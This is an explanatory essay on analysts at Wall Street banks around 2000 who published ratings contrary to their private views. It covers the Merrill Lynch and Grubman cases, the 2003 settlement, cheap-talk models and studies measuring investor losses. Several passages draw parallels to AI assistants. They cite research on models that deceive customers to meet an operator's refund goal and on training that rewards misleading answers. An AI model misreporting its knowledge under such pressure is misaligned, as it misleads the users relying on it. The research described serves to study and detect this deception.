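# When informed agents misreport what they know: the record of Wall Street analysts and its lessons for AI assistants under pressure to meet a goal

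## What is informed misreporting, and why does it pay?

Informed misreporting means telling an audience something that contradicts the speaker's own information. In a well documented case from around 2000, some Wall Street analysts at large investment banks, most famously Merrill Lynch, urged the public to buy stocks they disparaged in private emails. Favourable research helped the banks win business from the companies their analysts covered. In the Global Settlement of April 2003, ten of the largest US investment firms agreed with regulators to pay about $1.4 billion over these conflicts of interest. Two more firms joined in 2004.

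AI assistants can come under similar pressure. A company that gives its customers a chatbot may want an outcome, such as fewer refunds, that an honest answer would hinder, and researchers have begun to test what chatbots tell customers in that situation. For analysts, regulators have relied on structural separation, disclosure and audit. Structural separation removes the channels of pay, supervision and communication through which bankers could influence research. Disclosure tells the audience that the speaker has an interest in what the audience believes. In an audit, someone other than the reporter checks reports against evidence, and the findings have consequences.

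### Banks, analysts and ratings

An investment bank raises money for companies. When a company sells new shares, the bank helps set the terms and finds the buyers. Banks earn large fees from this work, called underwriting, and from advising on mergers. Many also run a brokerage, which trades shares for investors and supplies them with research. Sell-side analysts write that research. They follow a set of companies, usually in one industry, and publish earnings forecasts and ratings. Their readers include institutional investors, such as pension and mutual funds, and retail investors, who are individuals investing their own money.

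Ratings typically run from "strong buy" through "buy", "hold" and "sell" to "strong sell", though the wording varies by firm. Analysts rarely used the two sell ratings around the year 2000. Laura Unger, then acting chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, cited research in which 99.1% of brokerage analysts' recommendations were "strong buy", "buy" or "hold", according to Investment Executive's *SEC warns against analyst conflicts of interest*.

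The SEC's *Analyzing Analyst Recommendations*, a guide for investors, explains why analysts were under pressure to rate stocks favourably. Brokerages usually give their research away, while underwriting and other banking work can bring in more money than either research or trading commissions. An unfavourable report might alienate a client, and a company is unlikely to hire a bank whose analyst dislikes its stock. Some firms also tied analysts' bonuses to the number of banking deals they landed or to the profits of the banking division. The pressure is strongest on affiliated analysts, whose employers do, or recently did, investment banking work for the companies they rate. Brokerages also have a reason to resist this pressure, since one whose clients keep losing money will lose its reputation. The SEC adds that a conflict of interest does not make a recommendation wrong.

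### What shapes an AI assistant's answers

An AI assistant runs on a language model. The developer first trains the model to predict text, then trains it further by rewarding the answers that human raters or automatic graders prefer. Some developers also write down the behaviour they want. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) sets out the values that the AI company Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and Anthropic uses it in training.

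The company that deploys the assistant, called the operator, then adds its own standing instructions in the system prompt, which users often cannot see. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, notes that Anthropic publishes its system prompts while other labs keep theirs private. When instructions conflict, the assistant is meant to follow the developer's ranking. OpenAI ranks its own rules first, then those of the business building on its model, then the user's.

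An AI assistant is under goal pressure when its training rewards or its instructions favour an outcome that an honest answer would hinder. During training, a grader may score a pleasing falsehood above an unwelcome truth. An operator may also instruct the assistant to keep costs down, as in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), where a customer-service assistant deals with customers who are due a refund.

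### Error, bias and misreporting

Suppose an analyst rates a stock "buy" and the price then halves. The rating may have been an honest error, if the analyst read the evidence fairly and the company failed for reasons nobody could foresee. It may have reflected a sincere bias, if the analyst believed the rating but months of friendly contact with the company's managers had influenced that belief. Or it may have been informed misreporting, if the analyst thought the stock was bad and published "buy" anyway. The investor sees the same rating and bears the same loss in all three cases.

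These cases need different remedies. Better data reduces honest errors, and a second opinion from someone with no ties to the company may correct a bias. Neither helps when an analyst already knows the truth and has a reason to withhold it.

According to the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), to lie is to make a statement that one believes is false, intending the listener to believe it. The statement can be a lie even if it turns out to be true. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner lies in this sense when he invents a hiding place for a comrade to mislead his guards, even though the comrade happens to be there.

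The law can also judge an opinion by whether the speaker believes it. In *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), investors had sued over a company's stated belief that its contracts were legal. The U.S. Supreme Court held that an opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it proves wrong, but it is one if the speaker never held it. A chief executive who says "I believe our TVs have the highest resolution available" makes an untrue statement if she knows that a rival's resolution is higher, but not if she is sincerely mistaken. The Court added that a sincere opinion can still mislead by omission, for instance by implying an inquiry that the company never made. Stock ratings are opinions too, although the case concerned filings for a share offering, not analysts' research.

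*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures the distinction in AI models. It compares what a model states under pressure with its answers to neutral questions on the same point, and treats the neutral answers, if they are consistent, as the model's belief. It scores honesty by whether the statement matches the belief, and accuracy by whether the belief matches the facts. A model can therefore be highly accurate and still dishonest, and many earlier tests of "honesty" in practice measured knowledge.

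Some cases don't fit the definition of informed misreporting well. A palter is a true statement chosen to mislead, such as a report that lists only a company's strengths. Nothing in it contradicts what the analyst knows. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) applies the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of speech produced with indifference to truth to language models. A speaker who is indifferent to truth may have no settled belief for the statement to contradict.

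Intent is even harder to establish in a machine. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it will trade and deny trading, although nothing in it favours deception. That denial still counts as informed misreporting, because the term does not require intent. To investigate the cause separately, Shkolnikov compares denying a trade that took place, which protects the profit, with admitting a trade that never happened, which protects nothing. If a model tends towards only the profitable falsehood, the benefit of misleading probably plays a part.

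### How much a listener can learn

Economists call the general problem strategic communication. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) founded the field with a model in which a sender knows something that a receiver does not. The sender sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In the standard case, the sender wants a somewhat higher action than the receiver would choose with full information. Messages do not directly affect either party's payoff, and the receiver cannot check them.

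Suppose a stock's quality is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The investor wants to invest an amount equal to the quality, but the analyst wants the investor to put in 0.1 more. Exact reports cannot last, because the analyst would add 0.1, the investor would learn to subtract it, and the analyst would then add more. Coarser reports can last if the analyst says "low" for any quality below 0.3 and "high" for any above. The investor then invests the average quality of the band, which is 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". An analyst who sees exactly 0.3 would like an investment of 0.4, which is midway between the two, and so has no reason to prefer either word. The analyst prefers "low" when the quality is lower and "high" when it is higher, and so has no reason to misreport the band. If the analyst's bias shrinks to 0.05, three bands become possible. If it is 0.25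 or more, no division into bands works, and the investor does best to ignore the analyst.

Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibrium messages always take this banded form and that, under some further assumptions, they carry more information when the two parties' interests are closer. The receiver in their model loses detail but is never misled on average, because both parties know the sender's bias, but real investors often do not know which analysts are biased.

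A cruder example brings that in. Let 40% of the stocks that analysts cover be good. Honest analysts say "buy" only for good stocks, and conflicted analysts say it always. If a share q of analysts is conflicted, a "buy" can come from any analyst looking at a good stock (probability 0.4) or from a conflicted analyst looking at a bad one (0.6q). The chance that a "buy" is good is therefore

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6q).

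Suppose a $1,000 investment gains $100 in a good stock and loses $100 in a bad one. A trusting listener hears 100 ratings and invests $1,000 in every stock rated "buy."

| Share of analysts conflicted (q) | Chance that a "buy" is good | Trusting listener's result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | +$4,000 |
| 0.25 | 73% | +$2,500 |
| 0.5 | 57% | +$1,000 |
| 0.75 | 47% | −$500 |
| 1 | 40% | −$2,000 |

At q = 0.5 the listener buys 70 stocks, expects all of them to rise, and loses $3,000 on the 30 bad ones. Once q passes two thirds, following every "buy" loses money overall. A listener who knows q but cannot tell the analysts apart should then ignore them all, which wastes the honest analysts' work.

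A listener who knows which analysts are conflicted can recover only part of the loss from misreporting. At q = 0.5, a listener who follows only the honest analysts buys 20 good stocks and earns $2,000, double what the trusting listener earns. That is still half of what the listener would earn if every analyst reported honestly, because the listener never learns what the conflicted analysts know about the other 20 good stocks.

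Investors as a group do seem to discount good news. *Credibility and Cheap Talk of Securities Analysts* (Blanes i Vidal, 2003) models an investor who cannot tell whether an analyst is honest or biased, and who therefore grows more suspicious as forecasts get rosier. It tests the model on a large database of earnings forecasts. When an average analyst forecast earnings 10 cents per share above the consensus, actual earnings came in only 2 cents above it. When the forecast was 10 cents below, earnings came in 13 cents below. Share prices rose by 0.15% on the day of the good news and fell by 0.7% on the day of the bad. Good news from analysts with a record of over-optimism did not raise the price at all. But these are reactions of the whole market, which professionals dominate. Individuals accounted for 4% of order flow on the New York Stock Exchange in May 2000, so retail investors could have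 taken every "buy" at face value without much effect on these figures.

### When misreporting pays

In Crawford and Sobel's model, lying itself carries no penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds a deterrent, which may be a penalty after a check, the effort of falsifying evidence or a plain dislike of lying. Affiliated analysts are among Kartik's examples. Reports come close to the truth when the deterrent is very strong, while inflated reports crowd together at the top of the scale when it is near zero. In between, listeners expect some inflation and discount every report, so an analyst who reported truthfully would leave them with too low an opinion of the stock.

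The speaker's choice comes down to a simple condition. Misreporting pays when

G > p × F + c,

where G is the gain from misreporting, p the chance of detection, F the penalty and c the private cost of lying, such as shame or the labour of keeping up the story.

Suppose a favourable rating on a bad stock adds $300,000 to an analyst's bonus. The chance of detection is 2%, the penalty would be $5 million in fines and lost earnings, and the analyst would pay $50,000 to avoid the discomfort of lying. (All four figures are invented.) The expected penalty is $100,000, which brings the full cost of misreporting to $150,000, half of what the analyst gains. The bank's incentives differ because it collects the underwriting fee and may leave the analyst to bear much of the penalty. A bank can therefore gain from pressing for a rating that an analyst would not otherwise publish.

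An operator can make the same calculation for an AI assistant, weighing avoided refunds against fines or lost customers. In training, G is the extra reward a misleading answer earns when nobody catches it, and F is the reward it loses when somebody does. Training for honesty corresponds to c. If misleading answers earn more reward on average than honest ones, training will tend to make the model more likely to give them, whether or not it weighs the gains against the losses.

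Each remedy is meant to change a particular term. Structural separation reduces G directly. If bankers have no say over the analyst's bonus, and the $300,000 falls to $50,000, lying no longer pays. Disclosure also aims to reduce G, by making investors more sceptical. A "buy" that investors ignore does little for the company's share price, so it is worth less to the bank. In the example, the gain would have to fall by half before the analyst stopped lying. Audit raises the expected penalty, p × F. With the other figures unchanged, it would have to raise the chance of detection from 2% to 5%, or the penalty from $5 million to $12.5 million, to eliminate the profit from lying.

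## What did the analysts believe, what did they publish, and who lost money?

Investigators learned what the analysts privately thought of their stocks mainly by reading their email. The New York Attorney General's office, under Eliot Spitzer, began investigating Merrill Lynch in the summer of 2001, after technology and telecommunications stocks had collapsed. *Wealth Transfer Effects of Analysts' Misleading Behavior* (De Franco, Lu and Vasvari, 2007) reports that five investigators went through 30,000 emails related to the bank's internet research group. State regulators reviewed more than 80,000 emails and other documents at Goldman Sachs. The wider investigation also included the SEC, the New York Stock Exchange and the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), the brokerage industry's own regulator.

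The emails were dated, so the regulators could compare each private remark with the rating in effect that day. The firms and the two best-known analysts, Henry Blodget and Jack Grubman, settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no trial tested the regulators' interpretation of the emails.

### Merrill Lynch's internet stocks

Blodget headed internet research at Merrill from early 1999 to the end of 2001. Merrill's ratings had two numbers, such as "2-1", the first for the next 12 months and the second for the longer term. A 1 ("buy") meant an expected rise of more than 20%, a 2 ("accumulate") a rise of 10–20%, and a 3 ("neutral") a change of no more than 10% either way. A 4 or a 5 meant an expected fall. According to NASD's *Letter of Acceptance, Waiver and Consent*, which settled its case against Merrill, the bank gave only one internet stock a 4 in those years and none a 5.

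In September 2000 Merrill won the job of raising money for the European subsidiary of GoTo.com, an internet advertising company, and the internet group prepared to start covering GoTo's stock. Blodget asked a junior analyst for an honest opinion. The analyst saw no reason to own the stock, thought it could fall, and complained that ordinary customers were losing their retirement savings because Merrill did not want to anger GoTo's finance chief. Merrill's research managers wanted a rating of 3-2. A banker replied that the plan had been to publish a 3-1 once the share price reached $10, and that nobody wanted to see a 3-2. The price passed $10, and on 11 January 2001 Merrill began coverage at 3-1. When an institutional client asked Blodget that day what was so interesting about GoTo except banking fees, he answered "nothin."

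Merrill raised the rating to 2-1 in April, with the stock at $11.57, and the price nearly doubled in less than two weeks. On 6 May Blodget told an institutional client that the stock was "overdone", but Merrill still recommended it as attractive in reports on 22 and 23 May. On 25 May GoTo told Merrill that it was leaning towards another bank for its next share sale. Within hours an analyst sent Blodget a draft downgrade, and he replied, "beautiful fuk em." Merrill published the downgrade on 6 June, the morning GoTo announced the sale and named other banks as underwriters. Although the analysts had not believed in the stock, the rating turned out well for anyone who bought at $10 in January and sold that day, because they would have more than doubled their money.

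Merrill kept InfoSpace, which supplied technology to websites and mobile networks, at its top rating, 1-1, until 11 December 2000. By then the share price had fallen from $140 in January to less than $14. In June Blodget wrote of "enormous skepticism" about the company. On 10 July Merrill agreed to advise Go2Net on its sale to InfoSpace, and the next day it repeated the 1-1 rating. On 13 July Blodget called the stock a "powder keg", and in October he called it a "piece of junk".

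The InfoSpace emails also contained some optimism. A colleague replied to the "powder keg" message that the company's long-term story still held up. In October Blodget wanted to cut the price target from $100 to about $30, which was still above the market price. NASD nevertheless classed 13 reports on InfoSpace as fraudulent because they contradicted the analysts' private doubts without disclosing them.

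The contradiction is easier to measure for Internet Capital Group, a holding company with stakes in online businesses. Merrill rated the stock 2-1, predicting a gain of 10–20% within a year. On 5 October 2000, with the stock between $12 and $15, Blodget wrote that it was "Going to 5", a fall of roughly 60%. The next day he told a Merrill financial consultant that there was "nothing positive to say" until the company restructured and raised cash. The SEC, in *Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner & Smith Incorporated; Henry M. Blodget* (2003), contrasted this message with a favourable report from September. But the stock was at about $23 when that report came out, and Blodget may have become more pessimistic as the price fell. Merrill's next rating change, on 9 November, is stronger evidence, because it lowered only the long-term rating and left the 12-month rating at "accumulate".

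Blodget used cruder language about LifeMinders, an online marketing company, in December 2000, and Merrill repeated its 2-1 rating on the stock 17 days later. NASD treated the research on LifeMinders, Internet Capital Group and three other companies as breaches of its advertising rules, and charged fraud only for the research on GoTo and InfoSpace.

### Salomon Smith Barney and UBS Warburg

Grubman, the most prominent telecommunications analyst on Wall Street, worked for Salomon Smith Barney, part of Citigroup. In November 1999 he upgraded AT&T to "buy" after years of rating it "neutral". According to the SEC's complaint against him, Sanford Weill, Citigroup's co-chief executive and a member of AT&T's board, had asked him to take a "fresh look" at the company. While doing so, Grubman asked Weill to help his children get into a selective New York preschool. The children got in, and Weill arranged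 for Citigroup to pledge $1 million to the institution that ran the preschool. AT&T then made Salomon a lead underwriter for a share offering in its wireless business, and the bank earned $63 million from the offering.

Grubman later wrote in private emails that he had upgraded AT&T to get the preschool places. When the emails leaked, he said he had made the story up to impress someone, as Time's *Did Sandy Play Dirty?* recounts. Weill also denied wrongdoing. The AT&T case is weak evidence of informed misreporting. The regulators charged that the report left out material facts, including Grubman's conflict of interest, and an analyst can have a bad motive for a rating and still believe it.

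Grubman's emails about Focal Communications, a small telecommunications company, contradict his published rating. Focal had paid Salomon about $11.8 million in banking fees. On 21 February 2001, with the stock at $15.50, Salomon published a note repeating its "buy" rating and $30 price target. Focal complained that the note was not favourable enough. Grubman then told two bankers that the proper rating was a 4 ("underperform"), and that every smart investor expected the stock to go to zero. He threatened to publish the 4 if he heard another word from the company. At the end of April, with the price at $6.48, Salomon again advised investors to buy.

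The SEC's *Litigation Release No. 18112* (2003) states that a telecommunications analyst at UBS Warburg recommended Interspeed, a banking client, while privately believing that investors should short the stock (bet that its price would fall). GlobeNewswire's *Investors Win Victory Against UBS Warburg in Analyst Research Lawsuit* (2004) summarises a complaint by investors who sued the bank. According to the complaint, the analyst published a "buy" on 3 January 2000, and two days later warned a member of the bank's sales force not to put people into the stock. When asked why it was a short, the analyst blamed "creative accounting". If those dates are right, the analyst is unlikely to have simply changed their mind.

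### How bankers influenced the research

Bankers' influence began with the choice of companies to cover. Under Blodget, the companies that Merrill's internet group started covering were mostly current or potential banking clients. One junior analyst who could not understand Go2Net's business expected the group to cover it anyway "if there is some banking revenue attached", although in the end it did not. At Lehman Brothers, an analyst offered to cover a company in exchange for a role in a deal, according to the Alabama Securities Commission's settlement order *In the Matter of Lehman Brothers Inc* (2003).

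Bankers then had a say in what the reports contained. Lehman's bankers routinely read drafts, partly to make sure the reports would help bring in business. Merrill's rules generally barred analysts from showing unpublished ratings to bankers or to the companies being rated, but some did anyway. One sent a draft to the finance chief of the industrial company Tyco, promised not to publish it before hearing back, and added, "LOYAL TYCO EMPLOYEE!"

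An episode at Merrill comes close to a controlled comparison. In November 2000 an analyst drafted one note downgrading three wireless internet companies, Aether, OpenWave and InfoSpace, from 1-1 to 2-1. Aether's bankers at Merrill objected, as did Aether's managers when they met the analysts. In December Merrill downgraded the other two companies and left Aether at 1-1. Aether's managers may have had good arguments, but the analyst had already told colleagues that if banking was the top concern, they should all at least agree on that.

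Companies resented low ratings, and bankers used that resentment to argue against downgrades. After the telecommunications company Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, Grubman wrote that six similar companies "must not remain buys". Salomon's head of investment banking told him not to downgrade them, because the bank would anger the companies and lose business. Grubman kept the "buy" ratings for two to six months. In June he wrote to Salomon's head of US equity research that most of the bank's clients were "going to zero" and that he had met "huge pushback from banking".

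Bankers also helped to evaluate the analysts. Lehman's bankers filled in a yearly form on whether an analyst made winning new share sales a priority and pitched effectively to clients. Salomon's bankers ranked Grubman first among the bank's analysts for 2000, while the brokers who served its retail customers ranked him last, and hundreds of them sent in negative comments. Grubman wrote that he never worried much about reviews, and pointed to the hundreds of millions of dollars he had brought in.

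Finally, banking revenue affected pay. One Lehman analyst had a salary of $200,000 and a guaranteed bonus of $4.8 million. The bonus rose by $1 million when banking revenue linked to the analyst reached $50 million, and by another $1 million for each further $25 million, up to a maximum bonus of $8.8 million. An analyst at $49 million would have gained $1 million from a deal that brought the bank $1 million. Only six of Lehman's roughly 100 senior analysts had contracts that tied bonuses directly to banking revenue, but managers also considered that revenue when setting the others' bonuses. Grubman earned more than $48 million between 1999 and 2001, while Salomon collected over $790 million in banking fees from the companies he covered.

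Analysts still had some power. Merrill's internet group and Grubman both vetoed deals they could not support. After the Aether episode, Blodget warned the bankers that his group would start rating stocks "like we see them" unless managers issued guidance on sensitive clients.

### Did favourable ratings win business?

Ljungqvist, Marston and Wilhelm (2003), in *Competing for Securities Underwriting Mandates*, tested whether favourable research won banks mandates, the contracts to manage a sale of shares or bonds. They studied 16,625 US debt and equity offerings between December 1993 and June 2002. For each offering, they compared the winner with the other large banks that could have competed for it, about 24 banks on average. They measured how favourable each bank's rating was relative to the median of its rivals' ratings, and whether the bank had recently upgraded the stock by more than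 its rivals.

Analysts at the winning banks were slightly more optimistic than those at the losing banks. But analysts tend to be more optimistic about their bank's existing clients, who tend to rehire the bank whatever the analyst writes. To separate the effect of optimism from that of the existing relationship, Ljungqvist and colleagues predicted each analyst's optimism from factors such as the analyst's reputation and the fees at stake, then tested whether predicted optimism made a bank more likely to win.

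Ljungqvist and colleagues found no sign that favourable ratings helped banks win offerings. Larger upgrades reduced a bank's chance of winning an equity offering, and more favourable ratings reduced its chance of winning a debt offering. Past business with the company mattered far more. Banks that covered a company and won its equity offering had handled, on average, 46% of the equity money it had raised in the previous five years. Having a top-ranked analyst also helped in equity offerings. Ljungqvist and colleagues think the likely reason is that a company selling shares needs a bank that investors trust, and inflated ratings weaken that trust.

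The result depends heavily on the statistical correction. Without it, upgrades appear to increase a bank's chance of winning equity offerings. The method also could not show whether the level of a rating, as opposed to an upgrade, affected equity offerings. It could not capture the promises of favourable coverage that banks reportedly made to companies before those companies went public.

A finding about the average offering also may not hold for every offering. For example, the SEC alleged that AT&T chose Salomon in large part because of Grubman's "strong buy". Even if optimism did not win business on average, analysts had a reason to be optimistic as long as bankers believed it worked and had a say in how well analysts did.

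### The settlement

The settlement required the firms to pay $1.4 billion and to separate research from banking. Of that money, $432.5 million funded independent research and $80 million funded investor education, according to the SEC's *Federal Court Approves Global Research Analyst Settlement*. The rest was penalties and surrendered profits. Citigroup paid the most, $400 million, followed by Merrill and Credit Suisse First Boston at $200 million each (Ulick, 2003, *Wall St. deal is finalized*). Thomas Weisel Partners joined in 2004 and paid $12.5 million (SEC, 2004).

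Regulators permanently barred Blodget and Grubman from the securities industry. Blodget paid $4 million and Grubman paid $15 million. The SEC accused two of Salomon's research chiefs of failing to supervise Grubman, and each paid a $120,000 penalty and accepted a 15-month ban from supervisory work, according to Investment Executive's *SEC settles with former Saloman research executives*.

The SEC accused all ten firms of letting bankers improperly influence research. It brought the more serious charge of publishing fraudulent reports against only Salomon, Merrill and Credit Suisse First Boston.

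### Who lost money

Earlier researchers studied how investors traded on analysts' ratings, but they could not separate analysts who misled investors from analysts who were sincerely too optimistic. De Franco and colleagues got around this problem by using the settlement, which listed the stocks and periods for which a bank's customers could claim compensation. Many of these periods began with a damning private email and ended with a downgrade.

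The list contained 58 such episodes. De Franco and colleagues dropped six because the company had only just gone public and one because of a merger, and they combined two that overlapped. That left 50 episodes, lasting from a week to 14 months, at 46 companies, including AT&T, Focal and Interspeed. Merrill is not among the banks because its settlement set aside no money to compensate investors.

Not all 50 episodes are clear cases of informed misreporting. The regulators alleged outright fraud, meaning ratings contrary to the analyst's true opinion, in only four. They alleged exaggerated or unfounded claims in 34, undisclosed payments for research in eight, and a failure to keep ratings up to date in another four. In 16 of the 50, however, investigators found that analysts had privately sent negative opinions to institutional investors while the public rating stayed positive. One Lehman analyst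 told an institution that any stock "in my group" was a short, while rating them all a "strong buy".

De Franco and colleagues matched each episode with a company outside the sample that was as similar as possible in stock exchange, size, industry and average analyst rating. They then compared what happened to the two groups.

| Measure | Settlement companies | Comparison companies |
|---|---|---|
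| Change in the share of stock held by institutions | −4.8 percentage points | +1.5 points |
| Change in the number of institutions holding the stock | −21 | +2 |
| Change in the share of stock sold short | +1.7 points | +0.05 points |
| Daily net buying in small trades, as a share of volume | +1.3% | −0.8% |
| Daily net buying in large trades, as a share of volume | −0.4% | −0.5% |

Institutions reduced their holdings of the settlement companies while short sellers increased their bets against them. Most of the institutional decline came from a drop in the number of institutions that owned the stock, which fits the idea that analysts warned a select few. In the 16 episodes with known private warnings, institutional holdings fell 10.7 percentage points, more than twice the average.

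Holdings data come out only once a quarter, so De Franco and colleagues also looked at individual trades. They attributed trades of fewer than 1,000 shares to individuals and trades of more than 10,000 to institutions, and ignored those in between. Individuals bought more than they sold, like the trusting listener in the earlier example. Institutions bought about as much as they sold overall, but they were net sellers in each of the first three months.

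To estimate losses, De Franco and colleagues multiplied each day's net purchases by the change in price between that day and the end of the episode. For example, if individuals bought 1,000 more shares than they sold on a day when the price was $20, and the price was $12 when the episode ended, they lost $8,000. Across all 50 episodes, individuals lost $2.2 billion and institutions lost $845 million. Individuals lost more than two and a half times as much, even though institutions did more of the trading. After adjusting for movements in the whole market, the losses were $2.0 billion and $762 million.

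De Franco and colleagues describe this as a transfer of wealth from individuals to institutions, but institutions lost money too, so they did not gain the $2.2 billion. Misleading research may not have caused all of the loss, because individuals were already net buyers of these stocks in the three months before the episodes began and might have kept buying anyway. But the estimate counts only trades made during the episodes, so it leaves out people who already owned the stock and held on to it because of a "buy" rating.

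Trade size is also an imperfect guide to who is trading. Brokers sometimes bundle individuals' orders into one large trade, and institutions often split a large order to avoid attention. When institutions split their sales, some of their selling shows up as selling by individuals, so the true gap in trading may have been wider than the measured one.

The regulators' choice of cases also limits the findings. They probably picked prominent banks that could afford to pay, and the most extreme examples of misleading research. Nearly all the companies were in technology, and most of their share prices fell, so the losses in these 50 episodes are a poor guide to the cost of biased ratings in general. De Franco and colleagues found no evidence that regulators chose cases according to which investors had lost money, so the selection should not have created the gap between individuals and institutions.

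The banks set aside about $433 million to compensate investors, roughly a fifth of individuals' estimated losses. Only customers who had bought the listed stocks through the bank at fault could claim any of the money.

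## How can a knowing misreport by an analyst be told from an honest mistake?

De Franco and colleagues studied 50 settlement episodes, and regulators alleged in only four of them that an analyst had published a rating contrary to the analyst's true opinion. Proving such a charge takes evidence of what the analyst believed, and investigators have no such evidence for most ratings. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of misreporting in observable data such as ratings, forecasts, share prices and funds' trades.

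*Underwriting relationships, analysts’ earnings forecasts and investment recommendations* (Lin and McNichols, 1998) distinguishes two reasons why analysts might favour their bank's clients. In strategic bias, analysts make their reports more favourable to help the bank win business. In non-strategic bias, analysts report honestly, and companies hire the banks whose analysts already think well of them. Only strategic bias involves knowing misreporting, but both produce the same glowing reports about clients, so favourable reports alone cannot show that an analyst knowingly misreported.

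### Comparing affiliated analysts with the rest

The simplest test compares affiliated analysts with analysts at other firms. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) studied 391 US companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. In the year after going public, these companies received 214 new "buy" recommendations, 112 from analysts at the lead underwriter (the bank that had managed the share sale) and 102 from analysts at other firms.

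| Average return, relative to companies of similar size | "Buy" from the lead underwriter | "Buy" from another firm |
|---|---|---|
| 30 trading days before the recommendation | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Three days around it | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| One year from the recommendation | −5.3% | +13.1% |

Lead underwriters tended to recommend stocks that had been falling, as if to prop up the price. After a year, the stocks they recommended trailed those recommended by other firms by 18 percentage points.

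Michaely and Womack tested whether the underwriters' analysts were simply worse at picking stocks by comparing each bank's recommendations of its own clients with its recommendations of rivals' clients. For 12 of the 14 largest underwriters, the newly public companies that the bank recommended did better when a rival had managed the share sale. If the banks had judged both groups equally well, a result that lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time. The banks could evidently judge new companies, but they did it worse when the company was a client.

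Lin and McNichols studied public companies that sold more shares between 1989 and 1994. They paired the last rating before the sale by the lead underwriter's analyst with another analyst's rating of the same company, published within 60 days. About 80% of the lead underwriters' ratings were "buy" or "strong buy", against 61% of the others. Fewer than 1% of the lead underwriters' ratings were "sell" or "strong sell", against almost 6% of the others. Yet the two groups' forecasts of the current year's earnings were nearly identical, at 7.04% and 7.09% of the share price.

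Investors who followed the affiliated ratings in this sample did no worse than those who followed the others. That conflicts with the 18-point gap Michaely and Womack found for newly public companies. Different methods may explain part of the conflict, since Michaely and Womack tracked each stock for a year, while Lin and McNichols stopped when the analyst changed the rating or dropped the company. Affiliated analysts may also know more about their clients, which would offset some of the bias.

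One result does point towards strategic bias. Share prices reacted about equally to "buy" ratings from affiliated and unaffiliated analysts, but fell further after an affiliated "hold" than after an unaffiliated one. Investors apparently took the affiliated "hold" as a disguised "sell". Lin and McNichols argue that if companies had merely hired banks whose analysts already favoured them, investors should have discounted all the affiliated ratings. A reluctance to publish "sell" ratings better explains why investors discounted only the "holds". Still, this is evidence of what investors thought the analysts were doing, and they may have been wrong.

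### The sincere admirer

The main objection to these comparisons is that companies choose their banks. Suppose the analysts at five banks honestly value a company at $16, $18, $20, $22 and $24 a share, and it is worth $20. The company hires the bank whose analyst says $24. That analyst then rates the stock more favourably than the other four, and investors who follow the rating lose money, even though all five analysts said what they believed.

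Analysts also choose which companies to cover. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *The Trouble with Good News* (1997) describes a study by Maureen McNichols and Patricia O'Brien of 523 analysts at 129 brokerages, covering 3,774 companies. Analysts tended to start covering stocks they liked and drop them when they stopped liking them. Their worst opinions therefore often went unpublished, and the average published rating would have been too favourable even if every rating was sincere. An analyst who quietly drops a bad stock harms investors who still own it by withholding information, but has not told them anything false.

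Banking ties can also distort an analyst's honest judgement. Michaely and Womack compare underwriters' analysts to parents who think their own children are special. They also suggest that analysts become attached to the price at which their bank sold the shares. If a stock seemed worth $18 at the offering, it looks like a bargain at $14. About half of the underwriters' recommendations were for stocks that had fallen by more than 20% since the offering. Both explanations fit the comparison between each bank's recommendations for its own clients and for its rivals' clients, because an analyst could judge a rival's client accurately and still sincerely misjudge their own.

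Michaely and Womack accepted that their data could not settle the matter, so they described their findings to 31 finance professionals and asked whether a conflict of interest or the winning bank's honest admiration for the company explained them. All 13 investment managers who replied chose the conflict of interest, as did 10 of the 13 investment bankers. The bankers' answers carry some weight because they reflected badly on their own industry. But respondents were guessing at what other people believed, they had to pick one explanation when both might be true, and press stories about conflicts may have influenced them.

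The timing of favourable ratings does not reliably show intent either. Lin and McNichols found that three years before a share sale, lead underwriters' analysts already rated the company 0.2 of a point higher than other analysts did on a five-point scale. The gap grew to 0.5 in the year before the sale, stayed there for six months after it, and fell back to 0.2 by the end of the third year. The early gap suggests that the analysts sincerely admired the company, while its growth before the sale suggests that they were trying to win the company's business. But the gap could also grow because companies choose to hire a bank when its analyst is most enthusiastic.

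Comparing affiliated with unaffiliated analysts could also understate strategic bias. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?*, point out that a bank with no current ties to a company may still want its business later, so analysts classed as unaffiliated may inflate their ratings too. If so, the comparison measures only the extra inflation that an existing relationship brings.

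### One analyst, two answers

In *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (2007, revised 2014), Malmendier and Shanthikumar tested the sincere-admirer explanation by comparing the rating and the forecast of annual earnings per share that the same analyst published for the same company on the same day. An analyst who sincerely admires a company should be optimistic in both, while one who is only promoting the stock has reason to inflate the rating but not the forecast.

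Analysts' ratings and forecasts have different audiences. Anyone can act on the word "buy", but a forecast of $1.80 a share is useful only to a reader who knows what other analysts expect. Malmendier and Shanthikumar studied trades on the New York Stock Exchange from 1993 to 2002, treating small trades as made by individuals and large ones as made by institutions. When an analyst revised a forecast, large traders tended to buy after an upward revision and sell after a downward one, while small traders bought after either. Large traders also discounted inflated ratings, and small traders did not. An inflated rating therefore brings in small investors without doing much harm to the analyst's standing with large ones, whereas an inflated forecast brings in few extra buyers and annoys the institutions that use it.

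Forecasts are also easier to check than ratings. The company reports its earnings within the year, while a rating often has no date by which it should prove right. Company managers add to the difference between ratings and forecasts, because they like high ratings but often prefer forecasts low enough for the company to beat.

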